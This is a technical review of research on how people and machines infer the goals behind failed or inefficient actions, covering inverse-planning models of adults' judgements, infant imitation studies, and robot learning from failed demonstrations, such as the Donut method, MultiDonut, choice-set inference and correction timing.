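Random error describes an unsteady hand well, but not someone who carries out a bad plan precisely. Suppose a person walks ten steps in the wrong direction. If the observer treats each step as a separate slip with a probability of 1 in 10, the probability of all ten is one in ten billion, so the observer would reject the true goal.

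Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, encountered a mild form of this problem when they compared the basic calculation with adults' judgements. Participants watched a film of a small circle, introduced as an intelligent alien, moving through a maze in which the letters A, B and C marked possible goals. The film stopped before the alien reached a goal, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

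The model represents the maze as a Markov decision problem, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and each action's result and penalty. Longer moves carry larger penalties, and the penalties stop when the alien reaches its goal. For each goal, the model computes the route with the lowest total penalty from every square. It then uses the softmax formula to turn the penalties into probabilities of each move, and applies Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the alien's moves. The model assumes that the alien knows the whole maze, so it doesn't track the alien's beliefs separately.

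This model assumes one fixed goal, so it can explain a detour only as noise. Baker and his colleagues therefore tried a version in which the goal occasionally changes and another in which the alien may visit a subgoal on the way. For comparison, they used a simple rule under which the goal is whichever one the latest movement points towards. The table shows the correlation between each version's predictions and participants' average ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

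| Version | Judging during the film (16 adults) | Judging an earlier moment in hindsight (16 adults) | Predicting a new path (23 adults) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal possible | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The fixed-goal version fitted the first experiment best with a β of only 0.5, which meant assuming that the alien acted very erratically. The version with changing goals could use a β of 2, because a change of goal could also explain the detours.

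The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because the alien was usually heading straight for its goal. The two differed on a few paths that the researchers had designed to separate them. In these, the alien walked round a wall even though a gap in the wall gave a shorter route to B. Its next steps suited A and B equally well, but participants rated A nearly twice as likely, evidently because they remembered that it had ignored the gap. The rule doesn't take earlier steps into account, so it gave the two goals about equal ratings. A model's ratings can therefore correlate highly with people's overall, even if it produces them in a quite different way.

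The experiments show that adults' judgements of unfinished and roundabout journeys resemble inverse planning. They do not show how adults interpret a plan that cannot work, because every alien either reached its goal or was still on its way when the film stopped.

### False beliefs and second thoughts

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) adds two reasons why a sensible person may not get what they want. The person may hold a false belief, or may make a plan and then abandon it.

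For the second, they use hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of something by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how impatient the person is. Someone with k = 1 per day prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, that person changes their mind and takes the $100.

In an example from Evans and his colleagues, Alice takes the shortest path toward a vegetarian café, but passes a donut shop just before she gets there and goes in. If she had wanted donuts from the start, she could have gone to a nearer branch. A model that explains errors only as random noise has to treat her route as a mistake. Their model can explain the route if she preferred the café from a distance and didn't foresee the temptation. Beth, who does foresee it, takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

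The algorithm describes a person by five things: what they believe, how much they value each place, whether they discount the future and, if so, foresee that they will, how strongly they discount it, and how noisy their choices are. It calculates how probable the observed path is under each combination in a grid, then uses Bayes' rule to weigh the combinations.

Beth's route has another explanation if it passes a noodle shop that happens to be closed. She may have wanted noodles and settled for the café when she found the door shut. How strongly the route suggests that she likes noodles depends on whether she thought the shop was open. If she did, a liking for noodles makes her route more probable, but if she knew it was closed, the route isn't evidence either way.

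To compare the model with people, Evans and his colleagues showed 120 participants two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then one of the two routes. These participants rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Other participants saw no earlier trips and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. For both routes, the three leading explanations were the same for the model and these participants, and false beliefs and plain preferences ranked ahead of temptation in both.

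In the last comparison, 50 people saw someone choose the donut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a 0.59 probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of participants thought the person did. The margin of error was ±7 percentage points, so participants may have been evenly split. They clearly did not just count visits, since most would then have chosen donuts, but the experiment is weak evidence that they attributed the donut visits to temptation, as the model does.

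### Plans that stop halfway

Unlike Alice and Beth, most people don't plan their whole route before they set out, and they sometimes fail because they looked only a few steps ahead. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built this limited planning into the model in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*.

The simulated person can search only a limited amount before acting, and the limit varies at random each time they plan. Very short and very long searches are both unlikely. The person explores possible future positions, usually those with the lowest total of path cost so far plus a rough estimate of the distance left. When the search reaches its limit, the person follows the unfinished plan to a promising position and plans again from there.

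In one puzzle, gems lie behind locked doors and each key works only once. The simulated person uses the first key on a door that leads towards the blue gem, without noticing that they need to collect two other keys first. This mistake puts the gem permanently out of reach. But someone who wanted the blue gem and looked only a few steps ahead might well open that door, so opening it is evidence that the blue gem was the goal.

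To infer a person's goal, the observer's algorithm keeps many guesses, each pairing a possible goal with a partial plan. When the person acts, the algorithm extends any plan that has run out, gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action, and drops those that predicted it poorly. It occasionally revives a discarded goal or revises a plan from the point where it went wrong. Unlike earlier methods, it never has to compute a complete plan for every goal.

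Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the algorithm's judgements with those of eight people who watched ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed. The correlation was 0.89, against 0.51 for a model with softmax noise and complete planning. Eight people are too few for firm conclusions, and the researchers described the comparison as a pilot.

They also measured how often the algorithm ranked the true goal first. Three quarters of the way through a path, it did so in 74% of the gem puzzles. The softmax model did so in 33%, no better than guessing among three gems, because its calculations had not finished even after 250,000 steps. When the researchers gave it the observed paths in advance, it reached 80%. Much of the new algorithm's advantage in accuracy therefore comes from needing less computation. The new algorithm still gave the true goal a higher typical probability, 0.61 compared with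 0.42 for the assisted softmax model.

The researchers had generated the inefficient paths with the same kind of planner that the algorithm assumes, which gave it an advantage. In a fairer trial using paths from five people, the algorithm ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem puzzles and 73% of the time in a game of spelling words with blocks.

### Mistaking the goal, the plan or the move

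Alanqary and colleagues kept this planner and added the confused goals and fumbled actions described earlier. A person who has confused the goal may recover at a later step. A fumble replaces the planned move with a random one. The researchers set the probability of a fumble at 5% after fitting the model to people's judgements.

The gem puzzles show most clearly why it is wrong to assume that people plan completely. A simulated person uses a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem, and has no key for the second. The 18 adults in the analysis recognised that the person wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that it was now out of reach. The model with limited planning made the same inference. The softmax model assigned a lower probability to the red gem and a higher one to the yellow gem, which needed no keys. It assumes that people foresee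 where their actions lead, so under this model the mistake was evidence that the person had never wanted the red gem.

In a second experiment, a simulated person stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When the blocks spelled "paer", the 27 adults in the analysis inferred that the intended word was "pear", and so did the full model. The softmax model rated "reap" more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

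Over the 16 paths in each experiment, the full model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with people's judgements of gems and 0.86 with their judgements of words. Simpler models did slightly better on stray moves in both experiments, and on short-sighted plans in the spelling task, where the plans went wrong by only one or two moves that are easy to explain as slips. The full model's added complexity matters when a mistake is large, as with a locked gem or a scrambled word.

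The researchers chose each model's settings to match the same judgements they then tested it on, which inflates every model's fit. The full model still matched the judgements better than the softmax model under almost all the settings they tried. But allowing more kinds of error makes the goal harder to identify, because almost any path can fit almost any goal if the person is assumed to have made certain mistakes.

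People could infer the goal without being able to say what the mistake was. When asked about the last two paths, participants noticed a mistake in 81% of the flawed gem paths and 70% of the flawed spelling ones, but they correctly identified stray moves only 20% of the time.

All these models assume the person's skill is fixed, but beginners improve. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still learning what works. They consider two kinds of learner. One has "no regret", meaning its average result eventually becomes as good as the best fixed strategy's. The other gradually settles into the choices that the softmax formula describes. For each kind, they prove that certain methods recover what the learner wants or that no such guarantee is possible. If the adult with the loop were the second kind of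 learner, the last drops should be stronger evidence of the goal than the first.

### Do infants calculate like this?

The models for adults are built with knowledge of what each action leads to and how much effort it takes. In *A Bayesian model of imitation in infants and robots*, Rao, Shon and Meltzoff (2007) suggest that an infant could acquire this knowledge in four stages. Babies first move their bodies at random and learn what each movement does, then copy other people's movements, then copy actions on objects, and finally infer intentions.

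In the first stage, a baby learns a forward model, which gives the probable results of each action in each situation. *A Bayesian Model of Sensorimotor Learning and Imitation in Infants and Robots* (Rao) combines forward models with sensory evidence. An infant who knows how its own hands behave could then work out which goal would make another person's movements probable. *Goal-Based Imitation as Probabilistic Inference over Graphical Models* (Verma and Rao) uses one learned probabilistic network both to infer the goal and to choose actions that reach it. *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Chung, Friesen and colleagues, 2015) applies the idea to a robot that learns the effects of its actions from its own experience.

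On this account, the observer chooses its own way of reaching the goal. Rao and colleagues describe an experiment that fits this. Meltzoff gave 18-month-olds a dumbbell too large for their hands after an adult had tried and failed to pull it apart. The infants did not copy the adult's grip. Some held one end between their knees and pulled the other upwards with both hands, and some pushed outwards from between the cubes. But infants who had learned only that the dumbbell comes apart would also have had to improvise.

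They also mention in passing that infants did pull the dumbbell apart after seeing Meltzoff's mechanical pincers succeed, the comparison missing from his 1995 paper. An observer has to decide whether something has goals before calculating which goal it has. If the pincers have no goals, their slipping is not evidence of an attempt. The adults who watched circles in a maze did not have to decide this, because the researchers had told them that the circles were intelligent.

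According to lecture slides from Texas A&M University, it is unclear whether the observer in this account can know what action the demonstrator took or has to guess it from how the situation changed. The slides also note that the account doesn't solve the correspondence problem, so an infant would still need a way to relate an adult's larger, stronger hands to its own.

*Bayesian Models of Human Action Understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) presents a model that fits adults' judgements quantitatively but accounts for infants' inferences only qualitatively, meaning that infants responded in the direction the model predicts. Many other explanations predict the same direction, so the close fit to adults' judgements does not show that infants make such calculations.

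Adults also had an easier task than infants. They could see every possible goal, as a letter, a gem or a word on a list, and only had to choose one. An infant with a loop and a prong has to think of the goal first, and none of these models explains how anyone does that. A close fit between a model and adults' ratings also doesn't show how adults reach their answers, because the ratings are averages, which can follow Bayes' rule even if no single person does. Baker and colleagues add that their models are compatible with two opposed accounts, that people apply a general theory of how rational agents behave or that they imagine what they would do in the other person's position.

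Researchers could test whether infants use the pattern of misses in this way. One group would see an adult drop the loop four times, alternately 2 cm to the left and 2 cm to the right of the prong, and another would see all four drops land 2 cm to the left. The loop comes equally close to the prong each time, so both groups have the same chance to notice the prong and to learn that the loop might fit over it. If the prong and the spot on the left start out equally likely as targets, and the aiming error is the same as before, the alternating drops favour the prong by about 7 to 1 and the identical ones favour the spot by the same factor. Meltzoff varied most of his misses but had no group that saw the same miss repeated. Infants who use the pattern should hang up the loop less often after identical drops than after alternating ones. If they hang it up equally often, either they are not using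 the pattern or their expectation that loops belong on prongs is too strong for four drops to overturn.

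## How can a robot learn when every demonstration has failed?

A person trying to show a robot how to toss a ball into a basket may miss every time. The robot can still learn the throw by trying movements close to, but not identical to, the person's until someone tells it that the ball has gone in. It doesn't have to infer the person's goal, as an inverse-planning model would. In *Donut as I do*, Grollman and Billard (2011) introduced a method of this kind that treats a failed demonstration as an example of what not to do. Their *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2012) describes the method in full and tests whether it extends to harder tasks.

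Robots that learn from demonstration usually need a teacher who can do the task. Almost anyone can teach a robot to pick up a cup this way, but few people can fly a helicopter acrobatically or ride a unicycle. Researchers teaching such skills either pay an expert or practise until they succeed, and they seldom report how long that took or how many failed attempts they discarded. Grollman and Billard wanted people to be able to teach robots skills they don't have themselves.

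Grollman and Billard's *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2011) cites Meltzoff's work with infants as an inspiration. Its method assumes that the person is trying to do the task and to correct earlier failures. If one part of the movement is the same in every attempt, that part is probably right. Where the attempts differ, the person was probably unsure, and the differences suggest what range of movements the robot should try.

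### From a bell curve to a ring

To demonstrate a task, a person moves the robot's arm by hand while the robot records the joint's position and velocity. The robot then fits a mixture of Gaussians, a sum of several bell curves, to these data. For any position of the arm, the mixture gives a probability distribution over velocities.

After successful demonstrations, the robot could simply move at the average of that distribution, on the assumption that the person's small errors cancel out. After failures, the average may just reproduce the failure. Grollman and Billard therefore replace each bell curve with a "Donut" distribution, which is lower at the demonstrated velocity and higher around it:

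D(x) = γ × N(x; μ, σ/a) − (γ − 1) × N(x; μ, σ/b)

Here N(x; μ, s) is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and σ is the spread of the demonstrated velocities. With γ set to 2, the formula doubles one bell curve and subtracts another. Because a is smaller than b, the subtracted curve is narrower, so subtracting it removes the middle and leaves a ring. For a single joint, the ring is two peaks, one at a slower velocity and one at a faster one.

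The numbers a and b depend on how much the attempts differed. The robot calculates an exploration value, ε = 1 − 1/(1 + V), where V is the variance of the velocities at that position. When ε is 0, the Donut closely resembles the original bell curve. When ε is 1, its density at the demonstrated average is zero and its peaks are three standard deviations away. Between these values, a and b change linearly with ε.

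In an invented example, the velocities of the failed attempts at one position follow a single bell curve with an average of 10 units. The table shows the formulas' results for three spreads of that curve.

| Standard deviation of the attempts | Exploration (ε) | Density at 10, relative to the bell curve | Most likely new velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% | 9.8 and 10.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 9.0 and 11.0 |
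| 2 | 0.8 | 20% | 6.3 and 13.7 |

If the attempts nearly agree, the robot copies them almost exactly. If the attempts are four times as spread out, it moves about sixteen times as far from their average. The units also matter because the rule adds 1 to a variance, so the robot would explore more if the same movement were measured in degrees per second instead of radians per second.

To make a new attempt, the robot starts at a random velocity and climbs to a nearby peak. At each later moment, it starts climbing from the velocity it just used, which helps it avoid jumping between the slow peak and the fast one. If the attempt fails, the robot adds it to the data, updates the mixture and tries again.

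The method can go wrong when failures lie on both sides of a success. If one throw was too slow and another too fast, a velocity between them may be right, but if one bell curve covers both throws, the Donut is lowest there. Inverse planning does the opposite. When a loop falls to the left of a prong and then to the right, the prong becomes a more likely goal.

### Standing up a block and tossing a ball

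Grollman and Billard tested the method on two tasks that used one joint of a robot arm. In one, the robot had to stand a foam block on end by hitting the part that stuck out over the edge of a table. It could not push the block all the way up, so it had to hit the block hard enough to stand it up but not so hard that it toppled over. In the other, the robot had to launch a ball with a catapult into a basket on the opposite wall. In both tasks, the robot began with two failed demonstrations by lab members.

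Without receiving a score for its attempts, the robot stood the block up after an average of 4.2 trials across ten pairs of demonstrations. It got the ball into the basket after an average of 6.7 trials across three pairs.

The researchers then scored each of the robot's trials to compare the Donut method with PoWER, an algorithm that usually improves on a successful demonstration. PoWER averages the settings of earlier trials, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and adds random noise. The researchers also recorded how many attempts people needed. The table gives the average number of trials up to the first success, with standard deviations in brackets.

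| Task | People | PoWER | Donut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing up the block | 5.2 (3.1) | 4.6 (2.2) | 4.3 (0.5) |
| Tossing the ball into the basket | 3.5 (1.7) | 11.0 (5.3) | 7.7 (0.6) |

Grollman and Billard acknowledge that the two algorithms' averages may not differ significantly. The Donut method was more consistent, which they attribute to exploring mainly where the demonstrators were unsure, whereas PoWER varies every part of the movement equally. But the basket task had only three pairs of demonstrations, so its standard deviations are rough estimates. The Donut method also did no better with a score than without one.

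These results only partly support Grollman's claim that the approach allows the robot to learn more quickly and outperform the human, which he made in *When robots learn from our mistakes*, a news item from the researchers' university, EPFL. People needed fewer than half as many attempts as the robot to get the ball into the basket. With the block, the robot needed fewer attempts than people, but not if we count the two human demonstrations it started from, which bring its total to 6.3, compared with 5.2 for people.

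Grollman and Billard didn't test either task with a robot that started from random movements instead of human failures, so we can't tell how much the demonstrations helped. They argue that random exploration would be unlikely to find the precise velocities required.

### One hole for each failure

The Donut method is hard to extend to several joints. The arm soon reaches positions that no one demonstrated, where the mixture poorly predicts what a person would do. Two Donuts that lie close together can also raise the density at each other's centres, so the robot may repeat a failure it is supposed to avoid.

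Grollman and Billard's alternative, MultiDonut, searches over a few settings that determine a whole attempt, such as the speed and angle of a golf shot. It fits one wide bell curve to all the failed attempts and then cuts a hole at each of them:

P(x) ∝ N(x; μ₀, Σ₀) × (1 − exp(−½d₁²)) × … × (1 − exp(−½d_K²))

The first term is the wide curve, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. Each d is the distance from x to one of the K failed attempts, measured in widths of that attempt's hole. At a failed attempt, that attempt's d is 0, so the whole product is 0. The robot draws a random setting from the wide curve and keeps it with a probability equal to the product of the other terms. Otherwise, it draws again.

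This also helps when the failures fall on both sides of a success. If two shots failed at speeds of 4 and 6, and each hole has a width of 0.5, the holes remove all the density at 4 and 6 but only a quarter of it at 5.

Six people attempted a simulated golf game and a more abstract task in which they had to use coloured feedback to find the correct settings. Grollman and Billard removed each person's final, successful attempt and gave the rest to several versions of the algorithm. The table shows the average number of trials that three of these versions needed in one of the harder tasks, which had only one correct point.

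| Person | Wide curve, no holes | Holes of equal width | Curve centred on the person's last failure, no holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 3,356 | 6,547 | 335 |
| G | 13,000 | 274,418 | 64,756 |
| M | 1,061 | 759 | 420 |
| K | 446 | 135 | 51 |
| J | 60 | 59 | 198 |
| D | 147 | 80 | 45 |

The first two columns of results show that avoiding known failures helped with four people's attempts, though barely with J's, and made the search much slower with the other two. Searching around the last failure worked best for four of the six people and was the best approach overall, presumably because people had been improving. When many settings led to success, all the versions did about equally well.

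Grollman and Billard concluded that robots need more information from people for harder tasks. A cluster of failed attempts could mean the person was close to success, or that they had exhausted that region and the robot should look elsewhere. They suggested that someone watching the robot could grade each new trial as "better", "worse" or "no change".

### Table tennis on an unreliable robot

In an unreliable system, the same settings can succeed once and fail the next time. Rai, de Chambrier and Billard, in *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems* (2013), tested MultiDonut on a humanoid robot playing a table-tennis game. The robot hits a catapult with one arm to launch the ball, then swings a racket at the ball with the other arm. Thirteen people played the game with a joypad and hit the ball in 53 of 266 attempts, or about 20%.

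The same launch could send the ball along a different path, and errors built up in the motors. When the researchers repeated the same settings seven times from eight starting points, they never saw a success after the fourth repetition.

To test whether the human attempts were useful, the researchers started MultiDonut with either five human attempts or five random ones. When it had to find only the delay between the launch and the swing, it did about equally well with either set. When it also had to find the launch speed, it learned faster from the human attempts. Five random attempts can cover much of the range of one variable, but they leave most of a two-dimensional space unexplored.

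Human attempts can therefore guide a search. But MultiDonut avoided failures after both kinds of start, so this comparison doesn't show that avoiding the humans' failures helps. MultiDonut also didn't learn only from failures, because some of the five starting attempts could be successes, and once it found a success, it searched around that instead.

Rai and her colleagues' main claim is that the robot performed more reliably than any individual demonstrator. People reached their first success sooner than MultiDonut but were less consistent afterwards. Those who managed ten successes in 20 trials also reached that number sooner than MultiDonut did. But MultiDonut did most of its searching without the robot. The researchers fitted a bell curve to people's successful attempts and counted a new trial as a success if its settings were close enough to the centre of that curve. After ten successes,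 MultiDonut passed this test 90 to 100% of the time, because its own distribution had become almost identical to the one used to judge it.

The tests on the physical robot are more informative, although they varied only the delay. MultiDonut hit the ball in 5 to 8 of every 10 trials, while repeating a single successful setting stopped working after about four trials. When a setting that had worked began to fail, the algorithm put a small hole there and moved to nearby settings. It used failures to adjust to a deteriorating machine, not to learn what a person was trying to do.

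### When the robot's body causes the failure

A robot can fail when it copies a demonstration that a person performed successfully. In *Robot learning by observing humans activities and modeling failures* (2013), Michieletto, Rizzi and Menegatti adapted the Donut method to this version of the correspondence problem. They used 34 recordings of people throwing a ball correctly and transferred the movement to NAO, a small humanoid robot. NAO could throw the ball only 5 cm because its forearm is very short, so they used the movement of the human elbow to control the robot's shoulder.

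Of the 34 throws, 11 went into a basket 40 cm away. Using only the 23 failures, the Donut method generated 15 new throws, and 11 went in. When it used only the successes, 13 of 15 went in, but when it used all 34 recordings, only 4 of 15 did. A robot that used the average movement missed in all three cases.

Oddly, adding successes to the failures made the throws worse, and Michieletto and colleagues do not explain why. The algorithm added each throw to the data before generating the next, so the 15 throws in a series aren't independent, and one poor series may be weak evidence of a real effect.

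### Who tells the robot that it has succeeded?

The Donut method treats everything the robot has done so far as a failure. If nobody stopped the robot after it stood the block up, the method would count that success as another failure and could lead the robot to avoid it. The table shows where the success signal came from in each experiment.

| Experiment | Source of the success signal |
|---|---|
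| Block and basket, no score (Grollman and Billard) | A check outside the algorithm ends the search at the first success |
| Block and basket, with a score (Grollman and Billard) | Cameras measure the block's motion or the ball's height, the researchers' formula turns this into a score, and a human observer stops the robot when it succeeds |
| Golf and the abstract task (Grollman and Billard) | The simulator, or a target point that the researchers chose |
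| Table tennis, search (Rai and colleagues) | Closeness to the settings of people's successful attempts |
| Table tennis, physical robot (Rai and colleagues) | Whether the racket hits the ball |
| NAO's throws (Michieletto and colleagues) | The researchers sort the original throws by whether the ball goes in, but do not stop the algorithm when a new one does |

In every case, what counts as success was specified from outside the failed demonstrations. The robot reached a goal that the human had missed, but it did not infer what that goal was. The Donut formula does not refer to a standing block. If the observer had instead stopped the robot when the block toppled, the same algorithm would have searched for a way to topple it.

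Ackerman added a note to his 2011 IEEE Spectrum article, *How Robots Can Learn From Your Pathetic Failures*, to correct this point, explaining that the robot can't yet infer a person's overall goal. This limits the comparison with Meltzoff's infants, because no one told them when they had done what the adult was attempting.

The method still uses failed attempts to decide where to look as well as what to avoid, because it assumes that a person who is trying to succeed will come close. But someone has to tell the robot that those attempts failed, and tell it when one of its own has worked.

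### Later work with only failures

Few researchers have followed Grollman and Billard in using failed demonstrations alone. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot learning, most datasets still consist largely of successful demonstrations by experts, and researchers often discard failures or label them only roughly.

Most methods that use failures also give the robot successful demonstrations or corrections from a person. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) describes methods of both kinds. *UNIQ* (2024) learns to avoid undesirable demonstrations, but it also needs a larger unlabelled collection that includes good ones. In *Learning from Failure* (2026), a robot corrects its own failures by comparing them with similar successes, so it has trouble with failures that are far from any success it has seen.

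*Learning from Successful and Failed Demonstrations via Optimization* (Hertel and Ahmadzadeh, 2021) presents an algorithm that looks for a smooth path that stays close to successful demonstrations, keeps away from failed ones and passes through points the user specifies. Given only failures, the algorithm avoided them and passed through the required points, but could not recover the shape of the movement. In another test, a person labelled each new path as a success or a failure, and after three rounds the robot found a way around an obstacle it couldn't detect. The user had already specified where the path should end, which was part of the goal.

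They also question Grollman and Billard's assumption that a failed demonstration comes close to success. If a person's attempts were far from it, a robot would waste time searching around them.

Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, used no human demonstrator. They had simulated robots move at random and people judge which movements had failed. They then trained a second program to measure how much a new movement differed from those failures, and rewarded the robot for moving differently. The simulated environment supplied the success signal by occasionally rewarding the robot as well.

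On most of six standard tests, this method scored higher than two methods that learn from expert demonstrations. But a standard algorithm that used no demonstrations scored even higher on three of the tests. The failed movements were random rather than attempts at anything, so they contained no evidence of a goal.

In *Track-and-Complete* (Idrees and Choi, 2026), a simulated humanoid learns from a single video of a person who tries to do something and fails, for example by falling off a log or missing a football. Idrees and Choi say no earlier method works with the same kind of input.

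A program reconstructs the person's movement from the video and adapts it to the robot's body. The AI model GPT-5 infers the intended outcome, estimates when the failure begins and writes three possible reward formulas. The robot first learns to copy the movement up to about the point where it goes wrong. It then gradually stops copying and learns to finish the task by trial and error.

| Task | Success with the start of the failed movement | Success with the reward alone |
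|---|---|---|
| Kicking a football into a goal | 100% | 0% |
| Walking along a log | 100% | 0% |
| Kicking a target | 99.3% | 0% |
| Jumping onto a box | 75.8% | 0% |
| Handstand | 56.3% | 0% |
| Backflip | 41.7% | 0% |

The robots that learned from the reward alone mostly stayed upright but never completed a task. This comparison provides direct evidence that part of a failed attempt was useful, which the block and basket experiments did not. Idrees and Choi chose videos with a usable beginning and an outcome that the simulated robot could achieve, so the method may do worse on failures that go wrong from the start. They also didn't test it on a physical robot.

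The handstand shows how hard it is to decide where a failure begins. GPT-5 placed the start of the failure about 2.5 to 2.8 seconds into the video, but the robot did best when it used the person's movement as a guide until about 6.7 seconds. By then the movement had brought it upside down onto its hands, so the robot only had to steady itself.

GPT-5's reward for the backflip gave only a small bonus for turning upside down, so a robot that stopped copying too early jumped backwards and landed on its feet. Idrees and Choi wrote the test of success for each task by hand rather than leaving it to GPT-5, and used success rates to choose among the three reward formulas. Their backflip test required the robot to turn completely upside down, land on both feet in the right area and stay upright for two seconds.

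## Can machines recognise a goal that the person never reached?

The robots that learned to throw from failed throws needed someone to tell them when the ball had gone in. A machine that inferred the goal could check its own attempts against it. Researchers have tried to build such machines in several ways, beginning with robots modelled on infants.

### What would I do in that position?

*The Robot in the Crib* (Demiris and Meltzoff, 2008) compares Meltzoff's studies of infants with the robots of Yiannis Demiris, an engineer at Imperial College London. To imitate someone, a robot has to compare the person's movement with its own. This is fairly easy for a hand gesture, because the robot can see its own hand and the person's, but harder for a head or face movement, which it can't see itself make. In 1997, Demiris and his colleagues got a robotic head to copy people's head movements by converting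 the camera images and the readings from its own joints into postures.

The robot also has to record the demonstration, whether as the whole movement, a few points along it or only the end. The end alone would be a poor choice after a failed attempt, since it would show the loop lying on the table.

Demiris's later system, HAMMER, uses forward models to recognise what a person is doing. As in Rao and colleagues' account of infants, these models predict the results of actions. HAMMER pairs each one with an inverse model, which computes the commands needed to reach a given goal. A robot can get rough inverse models by inverting its forward models.

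HAMMER runs many pairs at once, one for each action the robot knows. As the robot watches a person, each pair predicts what the robot would do next if it were in the person's position and performing that action. The system compares each prediction with what the person does, and raises or lowers its confidence in that pair. When the demonstration ends, it selects the pair with the highest confidence.

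In principle, this could work for the dropped loop. The pair for hanging up the loop would correctly predict the lift and the approach to the prong and be wrong only at the end, while the pair for putting the loop on the table would be wrong from the start. But Demiris and Meltzoff report no test with failed demonstrations, and the robot would already have to be able to hang up a loop. They also describe taking account of another person's beliefs, desires and intentions as a difficult challenge for robotics.

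Matsumoto, Ohata and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-directed Planning and Goal Understanding by Active Inference*, built a version of the teleological stance into a neural network that controls a robot. The network estimates the goal at every step of a recorded movement, so it can infer a goal before the movement ends. The goal can be a place to reach or a process, such as repeatedly raising and lowering an object. However, the network learned only from movements that achieved their goals, so it had no examples of how an attempt can go wrong.

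### What was the person able to do?

Someone who controls a robot arm with a joystick may be unable to make it do what they want. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give the example of a person teaching an assistive arm to carry a cup of coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright but can only avoid turning it over, so every demonstration spills some coffee. The robot has to work out whether the person tilted the cup on purpose.

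Whether a robot can recognise a goal that the person never reached depends on the choice set, which is all the movements the person could have made the robot arm perform. Jonnavittula and Losey apply the softmax formula from inverse planning to whole movements, and give each movement a reward that measures how well it serves the objective. The formula's denominator sums over the choice set, but the robot doesn't know the person's real choice set, so it has to use an estimate.

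Suppose a person's best attempt spills 75% of the coffee, and their only other option is to spill all of it. The robot considers two objectives, keeping the coffee in the cup and spilling it, and initially treats them as equally likely. In this invented calculation, the reward is the fraction of coffee kept or spilled, depending on the objective, and β is 5.

| Amounts the robot assumes the person could spill | Probability of "keep the coffee in" after one demonstration | After three identical demonstrations |
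|---|---|---|
| 75% or 100% (correct) | 78% | 98% |
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% (too many) | 8% | 0.06% |
| 75% only (too few) | 50% | 50% |

With the correct choice set, the robot infers that the person wants to keep the coffee in the cup, even though every demonstration falls well short of this. With too many options in the set, it infers that the person wants to spill the coffee, because it assumes they could have spilled nothing and so treats a 75% spill as intentional. Further demonstrations make it more confident in this wrong objective. With too few options, the robot learns nothing.

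Jonnavittula and Losey prove that this pattern always holds if people always make the best movement available to them. The best movement a person can make is also the best in any smaller set that includes it, so a robot that underestimates the choice set never rules out the true objective, and at worst learns nothing. If the robot instead overestimates the set, it may include a better movement that the person could not make, and the robot can then rule out the true objective and become certain of a false one.

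A robot that learns nothing is safer than one that learns the wrong thing, but it still fails a person who needs it to carry coffee. The proof also doesn't cover slips. If someone who can normally keep the cup level jerks the joystick by mistake, the robot may correctly include the level movement in the choice set and still infer that the person preferred to spill the coffee. The β in the formula has to account for such mistakes, because choice sets only account for what a person cannot do.

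The robot can't wait for people to show it everything they can do, because people try to demonstrate the task well. If a person can either tilt the cup or turn it right over, and β is 5, the robot has at most a 29% chance of seeing the cup turned over in 50 demonstrations.

Jonnavittula and Losey's robot instead generates its own alternatives from each demonstration. Some add small random errors, some use fewer joystick commands, and others hold the commands steadier. The robot assumes the person could have made any of these similar or simpler movements. If all of them would have spilled more coffee, the demonstration is evidence that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

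Ten students tested the method by controlling a robot arm with seven joints through a joystick that had only two directions of control. They gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks, and the researchers made each task impossible to demonstrate properly:

- The arm had to turn to get past an obstacle and drop rubbish into a bin, but students could control only the position of its hand.
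- Students had to stack a marker precisely while the researchers added random errors to the arm's movement.
- Students had to carry the coffee, but the cup tilted whenever the arm moved across the table.

The researchers compared their method with two others, one that assumed people could make any movement and one that considered only random variations of the demonstration. Their method estimated the true objective more accurately and produced movements closer to the ideal, and students rated it significantly higher. The method that assumed people could make any movement learned to reproduce what the students had demonstrated.

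This is good evidence that a robot can do better than its demonstrator without being given a success signal. But the researchers had told the robot which features of a movement might matter, so it only had to learn how much weight to give each one. They also imposed the limitations on the students, who may have coped differently from people who live with a disability.

### The moment when someone steps in

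A robot can also learn about a person's goal from its own failures, if the person is watching and can intervene. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) investigates what the timing of the intervention reveals. If a robot arm is carrying a block towards a blue hole, someone who wants the block there has little reason to intervene, while someone who wants it in the red hole has more reason the further the arm moves from the red hole.

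The researchers used recordings of 120 people who each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put shaped blocks into coloured holes. The arm sometimes aimed slightly off target or at a hole of the wrong colour. People could take hold of it at any time, and did so in 3,585 of the 7,435 recorded attempts.

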